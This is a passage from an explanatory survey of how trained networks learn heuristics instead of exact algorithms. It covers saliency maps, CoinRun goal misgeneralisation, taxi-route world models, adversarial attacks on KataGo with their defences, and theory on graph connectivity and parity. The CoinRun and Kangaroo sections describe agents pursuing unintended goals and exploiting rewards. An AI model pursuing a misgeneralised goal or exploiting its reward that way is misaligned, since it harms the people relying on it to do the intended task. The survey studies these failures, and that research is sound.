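Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already criticised the use of saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used the maps as evidence. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three had more direct experimental support.

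Atrey and colleagues also tested some explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through one side. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When they moved or mirrored the bricks, the highlighting did not reliably move with the tunnel. In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score. Replacing the score with random numbers made the agent play worse, but the map stayed almost the same. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

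An experiment by Greydanus and colleagues supports this more limited use. They trained some agents to imitate an expert on frames that had the expert's move encoded in a few pixels at the top. Other agents received random values in those pixels. The two groups looked the same when they played, but the saliency maps showed that only the first group depended on the extra pixels. The researchers already knew what the shortcut was because they had added it themselves.

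### Wrong goals and poor methods

An agent that watches the opponent's paddle is trying to do the right thing, return the ball, but uses a poor method. An agent can also keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, as happened in the game CoinRun. Each level is an obstacle course where the agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it elsewhere. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

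Langosco and colleagues call this **goal misgeneralisation** and distinguish it from a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck. They express the distinction by comparing two probabilities for the agent's path τ through the test environment:

p<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > p<sub>dev</sub>(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path if an agent pursuing some goal produced it, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is its probability under a range of policies that are not directed at a goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the inequality holds on average but the agent earns little reward. In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 6.7% for the path of a policy that got stuck. Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

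Success rates in CoinRun can be misleading, because an agent that ignores the coin may still run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.1% of test levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Running to the end of the level is also consistent with more than one goal. The agent might be trying to move right, or to reach the wall next to the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going. But the value network's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on it. The policy and value networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

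"Move right" could also be described as a heuristic for finding coins, so a wrong goal is not sharply distinct from a poor method. The distinction still helps predict how an agent will fail. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation is potentially more dangerous because an agent that keeps its skills can travel a long way towards a place nobody intended, while one that gets stuck does little.

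More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. These networks could learn to seek the coin, but in the original training levels, doing so earned no more reward than heading for the end of the level.

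Sometimes an agent fails because of the reward it was trained on. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb up to a captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. One HackAtari variation deactivates the monkeys so that they pose no threat. An agent that had learned to score by punching them could do badly in this variation even if it had been very good at earning reward in training.

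### Taxi routes and detours

Street maps allow a similar test of language models, since a person with a map can easily recover from a detour. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan based on real taxi journeys. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The networks never received the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

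One network trained on shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets. Both almost always predicted a legal next turn. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

Vafa and colleagues then sometimes replaced the turn a network had chosen with a random legal one, always leaving a possible route to the destination. The share of routes that were valid changed as follows:

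| Chance of a detour at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged a little under 40 turns. At a detour rate of 1%, a route of that length has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one detour. A fall of 30 percentage points therefore suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the first network fail. The second network was trained on random walks, so it had far more experience away from efficient routes.

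These failures occurred in networks that had passed the usual test of predicting legal moves. To illustrate why this test is weak, Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. Almost any column is a legal move for most of the game, so a program that chose columns at random would be right in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

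A stricter test compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both, which would give it a score of 100%. The network trained on shortest routes scored 10%, and the one trained on random walks scored 50%.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the second network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed above others. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

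### Learning a new task from a few examples

In a later study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, changed the question put to the network rather than its surroundings. Their method tests a network's **inductive bias**, meaning the kind of rule it tends to infer from limited data. They train the network further on many small sets of examples whose answers depend only on the true state of the task, such as the position of the pieces on a board. They then check how it extends each rule to new inputs. For yes-or-no answers, they measure:

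R = P(same answer | same state)

D = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

If the network generalises according to the true state, it should give the same answer to inputs with the same state, and often give different answers to inputs with different states. Both numbers are needed because a network that always answered "yes" would have R = 1 but D = 0.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found a different one each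 time. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in every sample.

Tests with the board game Othello suggest that networks may instead learn to group boards by their legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstructions were often wrong but still had the right set of legal next moves. In the inductive-bias tests, the networks also tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same moves. This grouping is enough to predict a legal move, but not to answer other questions about the board.

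The method measures what a network learns from further training, not what it already computes. A network could contain an accurate representation of the board that a small amount of extra training fails to use, so checking for one requires examining the network's internals.

### Different causes of the same drop

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the taxi networks and found that, contrary to the earlier conclusion, the one trained on random walks had an accurate internal map and used it. They could read the current intersection from its activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then replaced the code for the taxi's position with the code for another intersection. In 93% of 200 tests, the network's next move was the one that led to the destination from the new position. Without the replacement, it made that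 move in none of the tests.

The network made these errors because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's location. Its patterns of activation for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the right intersection is weak, the network can represent a wrong one instead. This happened mainly on long trips, when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such states made up 0.1% of states in familiar trips but 5.4% in the test used to draw the map. Detours make them more common because they push the taxi away from its destination.

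When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On trips with frequent detours away from the destination, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The second improvement was modest, so a weak signal does not explain every failure.

The same analysis supports the earlier conclusion about networks trained on shortest routes. In the shortest-route network from the table above, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position for only 12.7% of intersections, and they found little evidence of the connections between intersections. Both networks failed when detours were frequent enough, but the shortest-route network had a poor map, while the other had a good map and trouble keeping track of its position on it.

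A low score on a changed task is good evidence that a network does not reliably carry out the reference algorithm there, but it does not show which step went wrong. Beckmann and colleagues found that even the test with two routes to the same intersection could give misleading results. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes, the random-walk network's score fell from 98% to 17%, although it still located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in 99.8% of cases. The score fell because the rest of the journey was harder.

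They also found that the network gave similar internal codes to intersections with the same legal turns, much like the grouping in Othello. The network had an accurate map as well, and the grouping made its errors less harmful, because when it mistook one intersection for another, the turn it chose was often still legal. A network that groups states this way may therefore still represent them in more detail.

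A network can also score higher without having a better map. A smaller network trained on random walks completed 77.5% of the trips with detours, compared with 63.1% for the larger one. Their maps were of similar quality, but the smaller network lost track of its position about a third as often.

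## Searching for opponents that win: the cyclic-group weakness in Go engines

In the tests described so far, researchers either had an exact solution or had to guess which change would expose a heuristic. They can also search for weaknesses automatically by training a second network to beat the first. If the second network wins reliably despite being a weak player, the first must be making serious mistakes. The main example comes from Go, where nobody has an exact solution for the full game.

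### Groups, liberties and rings

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the empty points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour connected along grid lines form a **group**, and the empty points next to a group are its **liberties**. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes its stones. The game ends when both players pass, and the player with more stones and surrounded points wins.

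If E(s) is the set of empty points next to stone s, a group of n stones has this many liberties:

L = |E(s₁) ∪ E(s₂) ∪ … ∪ E(sₙ)|

Because the formula takes a union, each empty point counts once, however many stones it touches. The formula is the same for every shape, including a **cyclic group**, which loops around and connects to itself. A person can count its liberties by pointing to each one in turn.

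A ring of stones is in danger when it encloses enemy stones and the enemy also surrounds it from outside. Its owner can usually save it by capturing the stones inside first. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) say in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that even amateurs can avoid this trap almost every time.

### Training against a frozen program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo has the same basic design as AlphaZero and also learned through self-play. The researchers froze KataGo so that it could not adapt, then trained a much smaller network, the adversary, in games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

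The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it had no access to the weights. In its own tree search, it sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network. This models KataGo as if it played without searching, which is inaccurate but takes little compute.

An untrained adversary would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore trained theirs first against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions as the adversary's win rate rose. They then gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits (tree-search simulations) per move.

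The first adversary exploited a different weakness by leading KataGo, playing without search, to pass when passing lost the game. KataGo won only three of 250 games, although its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move. KataGo had trained under the automatic scoring rules used in these games, and it received the rules as part of its input. People might still count it as the winner of such games, because human players agree to remove hopeless stones before scoring.

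Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. When they trained a new adversary against this version, it learned to capture cyclic groups. Its training took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computation they estimated for training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later revised the KataGo estimate upwards, which lowers the share to 10%.

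### Win rates and the effect of search

The new adversary also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human at about 128 visits or more. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

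The adversary is nevertheless a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and in more than 2,300 games on a public server it earned a beginner's rank. In a typical game against KataGo, it gives up most of the board and places a small group that looks hopeless. KataGo surrounds this group with a ring of stones, and the adversary slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

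More search does help. An expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions, but with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them.

Training the adversary further against deeper search partly cancelled this benefit, because the adversary learned to set longer traps. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

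### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs trained through self-play. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program at the settings used. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was playing.

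Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was the strongest on a public server, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. He also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players later used the attack to beat several more programs.

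Beating KataGo through ordinary play is much harder. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to a Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The two cases involved different versions of KataGo and different time limits, so the comparison is only rough.

Pelrine's success also shows that the weakness does not depend on one exact sequence of moves. A person can describe it in a sentence and reproduce it in new games.

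### What happens inside the network

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself causes the error by comparing pairs of almost identical positions. One position in each pair contained a complete ring, and in the other they had broken the ring by moving or recolouring one or two stones, without changing the best move or which groups were safe. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

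The researchers then looked for corresponding differences in the activations. KataGo's network has about 40 main layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel has one activation for each point on the board. The activations for the two positions were fairly similar until layer 26, where two or three channels differed across the whole board. As a control, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed no unusual difference.

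The same channels stood out when the researchers compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on cyclic positions. But the two versions began to differ noticeably around layer 16, so layer 26 may only reflect an error made earlier. The researchers did not overwrite the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation changed, so their work did not establish that the error depends on those channels.

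David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), an online post about the attack. KataGo is a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu suggests that it counts liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. In symbols, stone s would send its neighbour t the message:

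m(s→t) = e(s) + Σ m(u→s)

Here e(s) is the number of empty points next to s, and the sum covers the stones u in the group that neighbour s, except t. Each stone then adds its own liberties to all the messages it receives. Wu's version also includes a correction for empty points that touch the group from several sides.

In a group without a loop, the messages stop at the ends and each stone's contribution arrives once, but in a ring they keep circulating. Suppose a ring of 16 stones has only one liberty, next to a single stone, so the opponent can capture the ring immediately. After 16 rounds of messages, each of the other 15 stones has counted that liberty twice, once from each direction. After 32 rounds, each has counted it four times, and the ring appears to have four liberties.

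A correct procedure would have to record which points it had already counted, which would use more of the network's capacity. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training does little to reinforce such a procedure. Small rings are common, and the network can easily recognise them within a few layers. On this account, KataGo uses a heuristic that matches the true liberty count for almost every group in its training data.

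Wu supports the idea with positions he edited. KataGo misjudged groups that formed a complete ring, but judged them correctly when he broke the ring while keeping the enemy stones inside surrounded. This counts against the simpler explanation that KataGo has trouble with surrounded stones in general. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also badly misjudged the cyclic positions he gave them.

These experiments are good evidence that the ring causes the error, but they do not show that the network counts liberties twice, because a network that treated every large ring as safe would make the same mistakes. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, but described the double-counting account as a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation". Testing it would require finding activations that encode the liberty count, then checking whether the count is too high for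 rings and whether correcting it also corrects the evaluation.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won only about 6% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and its win rate rose to 47% at 4,096 visits.

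Tseng and colleagues repeated this kind of attack on later versions. They also tested two other defences, repeated rounds of attack and defence and a different type of network. The table shows the main results, including the earlier one for May 2023. Training costs are given as a share of the cost of training the defended program:

| Defended program | Attack | Adversary's training cost | Visits per move | Won by the adversary |
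|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Cyclic | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
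| After nine rounds of defence | Cyclic | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

Extra search lowered the win rate of each adversary. Comparing the 65% win rate at 4,096 visits with the 56% at 65,536 does not measure this effect, because the two attacks used different adversaries against different versions of KataGo.

Between these two versions, KataGo's developer added positions from the first attack to the training data. The first adversary's win rate then fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. After only 293 more processor-days of training, a new adversary beat KataGo by building larger rings. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it had seen, but not all others.

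In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these defences, Wu explains why this might happen. Fights around a ring vary in many ways, such as the size of the ring, the state of the group inside and the number of liberties each group has. KataGo learns to handle the same kinds of variation in ordinary fights through self-play, but little of this seems to transfer to rings. Each adversary finds one or two of the remaining weaknesses, and its training doesn't reward it for finding more.

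In the "gift" attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would need to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Wu found that changing the repetition rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. The same shape is usually harmless, so his best guess is that the network learned to ignore the rule there. This would be another heuristic that almost always gives the right answer.

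For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo won most of its games against each earlier adversary when it used some search, but the ninth adversary still defeated it. The defended program was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

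A new adversary, not used in these rounds, also played a cyclic attack and beat the defended program in 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Training it took 5% of the compute used to train the defended program. The defence had therefore made attacks at high search levels harder to find, but had not removed the weakness.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which attention can carry information between distant points in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained it from scratch through self-play and estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. An adversary still won 78% of games against it when the transformer used twice that many visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

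This result bears on Wu's explanation. If the weakness came only from passing information between neighbouring points, a transformer should be able to avoid it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause and suggest that self-play is a likely one. However, a transformer could also learn to count step by step, and this one had much less training than KataGo. The attack's high relative compute in the table also reflects how little compute was used to train the transformer.

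Since these experiments, a contributor called hzy and the company ZhiziGo have supplied the KataGo project with two strong new networks, in March and April 2026. The results for networks from 2024 and earlier may not apply to the new ones.

### What successful and failed searches show

An exact evaluation would never rate a lost position as almost certainly won, so a single such error proves that an evaluation is not exact. KataGo often made this error for several moves after its last chance to save the ring. The adversary loses to human novices, so it did not win by playing better Go. But its win rate does not show what rule produces these errors, or how common they are, since the adversary searches for them.

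Failing to find an exploit is much weaker evidence than finding one. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for several years before Wang and colleagues published the cyclic attack, which as far as they knew nobody had exploited before. In the nine rounds of defence, the adversaries trained in rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against their opponents, but the ninth adversary beat all of those versions of KataGo. The earlier searches had probably got stuck, so their poor results didn't show that those versions were robust.

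Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. A successful attack sets an upper limit on this amount, but a failed attack doesn't set a lower limit, because a different training method might succeed with less computation.

By Wu's estimate, these positions hardly ever arise in ordinary play, so a weakness limited to them could make KataGo lose at most about one ordinary game in a thousand. For someone who uses KataGo to study normal games, the heuristic may be almost as good as an exact method.

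But the rings are legal positions, and KataGo's own moves helped create them from an empty board. An opponent who knows the weakness can make a rare position appear in nearly every game, so the one-in-a-thousand figure depends on who is playing and does not apply to opponents like Pelrine.

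## Why training can favour a heuristic: results from theory

Wu attributes KataGo's weakness partly to what training reinforces. Nobody has proved a claim like this for a network as large as KataGo's, but researchers have proved results for much simpler networks and tasks about when training leads to the reference algorithm rather than a heuristic.

A trained network can follow the reference algorithm only if three conditions hold. Some setting of its weights must implement the algorithm, the training procedure must be able to find such a setting, and that setting must score better on the training data than any heuristic the network could use instead. The remedy depends on which condition fails. A larger network may help if no setting of the current network's weights implements the algorithm, but it may not help if a heuristic scores at least as well on the training data.

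### Connectivity and powers of a matrix

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines all three conditions for one task. A graph is a set of points (nodes), some of which are joined by lines (edges). The network must determine, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them.

It receives the graph as an **adjacency matrix** A, a table with one row and one column for each node. An entry is 1 if an edge joins the row's node to the column's node, and 0 if not. Ye and colleagues also give every node a self-loop, an edge to itself, so the diagonal entries are all 1.

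Multiplying A by itself k times gives a matrix Aᵏ whose entry for nodes i and j counts the walks of k steps from i to j. The self-loops allow a walk to stay where it is for a step. Suppose a graph consists of the chain 1–2–3–4 and a separate node 5. The rows for node 1 are:

| | To node 1 | To node 2 | To node 3 | To node 4 | To node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
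| A³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Node 3's entry first becomes positive in A² and node 4's in A³, because they are two and three steps away. Node 5's entry is zero in every power. The reference algorithm computes a high enough power and outputs "connected" wherever the entry is positive. The power must be at least the graph's **diameter**, here meaning the largest number of steps on a shortest path between any two connected nodes.

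A transformer can reach high powers quickly. Ye and colleagues studied a simplified "disentangled" transformer, which consists only of attention and stores each layer's output next to the earlier ones instead of adding them together. Leaving out a scaling factor, each layer computes:

new output = ReLU(H W Hᵀ) H

H is the layer's input, Hᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, W contains the learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. H appears three times, so if W leaves its input unchanged, a layer that receives A can produce A³. The next layer can turn A³ into A⁹. A network with L layers can therefore solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three.

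Ye and colleagues also proved that this limit, which they call the network's capacity, is exact if no weight is negative and the graphs have enough nodes (23 are sufficient for two layers). The proof has two cases. If the network ever marks two unconnected nodes as connected, there is a graph that reproduces this error and also contains a path of 3ᴸ + 1 steps. If it never makes such an error, each layer can at most triple the distance information spreads, so the network misses any connection longer than 3ᴸ steps.

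Trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, even though their weights could be negative. Two-layer networks were over 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 steps apart, but neither was reliable at longer distances. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps.

### A heuristic based on the number of edges

Being able to express the algorithm did not ensure that a model would learn it. Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on a billion random 20-node graphs, in which each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of sharing an edge. On new random graphs, it almost always got every pair right. They then tested it on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, and on graphs made of two separate ten-node cliques, which are groups where every node shares an edge with every other. It got almost none of either kind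 completely right.

Both types of graph are within the network's capacity, since the chains have diameter 9 and the cliques have diameter 1. Adding layers and searching extensively for better training settings did not solve the problem.

To explain the failure, Ye and colleagues assumed that a network treats all nodes alike, whatever their numbering. They proved that each layer's weights then have the form:

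W = P ⊗ I + Q ⊗ J

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and J is a matrix of ones. P and Q are small matrices of learned numbers, and ⊗ means that each entry multiplies a full copy of I or J. The trained disentangled networks came close to this form without being constrained to it.

The part with I is the algorithmic channel. It passes information only between nodes that have a neighbour in common, and so builds up powers of A. The part with J is the heuristic channel. It adds up each node's row before comparing nodes. The sum of a node's row in A is its **degree**, the number of edges it has. In its simplest form, this channel scores a pair of nodes by multiplying their degrees. This score is a useful clue on random graphs because nodes with many edges tend to belong to the same large connected group.

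Two separate triangles show the difference. With its self-loop, each node has a degree of 3:

| Pair of nodes | Algorithmic channel (entry of A²) | Heuristic channel (product of degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| In the same triangle | 3 | 9 |
| In different triangles | 0 | 9 |

During training, the effect of a slightly stronger heuristic channel on the average error is proportional to the average over training graphs of:

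Σ<sub>unconnected pairs</sub> D − Σ<sub>connected pairs</sub> D × (1 − p)/p

D is how much the change raises a pair's score, and p is the network's current probability that the pair is connected. Training weakens the heuristic if the result is positive and strengthens it if the result is negative.

The factor (1 − p)/p gives most of the influence to connected pairs that the network gets wrong. It is about 0.01 when p = 99% and 99 when p = 1%, so if D is the same for all pairs, one connected pair at 1% cancels the effect of 99 unconnected pairs. The algorithmic channel gives a score of zero to any pair beyond the network's capacity, however strong the channel becomes. Connected pairs beyond that capacity therefore keep their large influence until the heuristic raises their scores.

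At the start of training, p is low for all connected pairs, so both channels grow. In a one-layer network, this phase lasted for about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the outcome depends on the training data. If nearly all graphs are within capacity, the algorithmic channel handles their connected pairs, and errors on unconnected pairs shrink the heuristic channel. If many connected graphs are beyond capacity, the heuristic channel keeps growing.

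The theorem on removing the heuristic assumes that the first sum outweighs the second at the weights where training ends, which is a demanding condition. Choosing suitable graphs makes this more likely, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Training within the network's capacity

As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose training only on graphs that the network can solve. They trained a one-layer network with a capacity of 3 on random eight-node graphs. When they kept only graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the algorithmic channel came to account for nearly 100% of the weights, measured by their squared size.

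They then repeated the experiment with the standard two-layer transformer, keeping only graphs with a diameter of at most 9. This network solved the two-chain graphs that the earlier one had failed on and did better on cliques.

The limit on graph diameter has to be set carefully. With a maximum of 2, the one-layer network did not generalise well to longer chains, and with a maximum of 4, it began to rely on the heuristic again. Training therefore needs graphs at the edge of the network's capacity. A few graphs beyond that capacity do little harm, since networks still solved the two-chain graphs perfectly as long as the algorithmic channel made up more than roughly 90% of the weights.

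Adding unusual levels helped in CoinRun because the network could learn the behaviour they rewarded, but the extra examples here reward a behaviour that the network can only imitate with a heuristic.

The result is still a partial algorithm. Without its heuristic channel, the network never classifies nodes in separate groups as connected, but it wrongly classifies connected nodes more than 3ᴸ steps apart as unconnected. The remedy also requires developers to know the network's capacity and to measure the difficulty of every training example. Difficulty is easy to measure for graphs, but nobody has a comparable measure for most positions in chess or Go.

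### Shortcuts through long computations

Depth also limits transformers on tasks that people solve one step at a time. A transformer usually has far fewer layers than its input has symbols, so it cannot use one layer for each step. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how transformers can solve these tasks with fewer layers than steps.

Their tasks were finite automata, simple machines that read one symbol at a time and are always in one of a fixed number of states. The new state depends only on the old state and the new symbol:

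q<sub>t</sub> = δ(q<sub>t−1</sub>, σ<sub>t</sub>)

Here q is the state, σ is the symbol and δ is the machine's fixed rule. For example, a lamp might respond to two commands, "toggle" and "off". A person would probably find its state after toggle, off, toggle, toggle by following the commands in order.

A network can instead combine neighbouring commands. The first two together leave the lamp off whatever its earlier state, and the last two change nothing. Combining these two results shows the lamp ends up off. Four commands take two rounds of combining, eight take three, and 100 take seven. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this for any finite automaton, using a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

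Here, a **shortcut** is a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. Such a shortcut isn't a heuristic, because it gives the right state for every sequence of the length it was built for. For many automata, the depth doesn't have to grow. For others, such as one that tracks the order of five objects as they are rearranged, the depth must grow unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

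Parity needs only one layer. Attention counts the 1s in the string, and the neurons then work out whether the count c is odd. For strings of three bits, three neurons are enough:

parity = ReLU(c) − 2 ReLU(c − 1) + 2 ReLU(c − 2)

The formula gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each extra bit requires another term. Without the last term, the formula is still correct for counts up to 2 but gives −1 for a count of 3. If the training strings never contained three 1s, learning that term would not reduce the training loss.

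Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. But training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as it continued.

They then tested the parity networks on sequences with a different proportion of 1s. In training, each symbol had a 50% chance of being a 1, so the counts clustered around 50. Even among a million such sequences, the chance that any contains 80 or more 1s is only about one in 1,800. Accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from 50%, and the networks did worse on counts that were uncommon in training. It also fell sharply on longer sequences, much like the accuracy of the counting transformer in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*

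These failures suggest that the networks had learned the shortcut only for familiar counts, which would make it a partial algorithm. Liu and colleagues found some attention heads that spread their attention evenly over the sequence, as counting requires, but did not work out the networks' full method.

Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each symbol, remained perfectly accurate in the same tests. Transformers did too when Liu and colleagues trained them to write down each intermediate state and attend mainly to recent symbols. Such a transformer needs to learn only how one symbol changes the state, and every step provides an example of this. However, it is slower because it has to carry out the steps one after another.

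### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is a standard example of a function that gradient descent struggles to learn. These transformers probably learned it because they had to give the parity after every symbol, so they could start by learning from the first few. The negative results below are about networks that learn only from the answer for the whole string. A value network has a similar problem in Nim, where the nim-sum consists of several parities.

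Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average error, then adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces it. For parity, the effects of different examples almost cancel out.

In a small example with three bits, each written as +1 or −1, the right answer is their product, which is +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. A neuron computes ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b), where b is an adjustable constant that starts at zero. With a simple measure of error, the signal for adjusting b is proportional to the sum of the right answers on the strings where the neuron is active, divided by the total number of strings.

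- If the weights are 1, 1 and 1, the neuron is active on four of the eight strings. The string of three +1s has the answer +1, and the three strings with a single −1 have the answer −1. The signal is (1 − 3)/8, or −0.25.
- If the weights are 3, 1 and 1, the neuron is active whenever the first bit is +1. The four answers are +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the signal is zero. The signals for the three weights also cancel exactly.

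Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that near-cancellation is normal for a neuron with random weights. If s is the signal, b is zero and the parity depends on k bits, then:

average of s² < 6e<sup>−k/4</sup>

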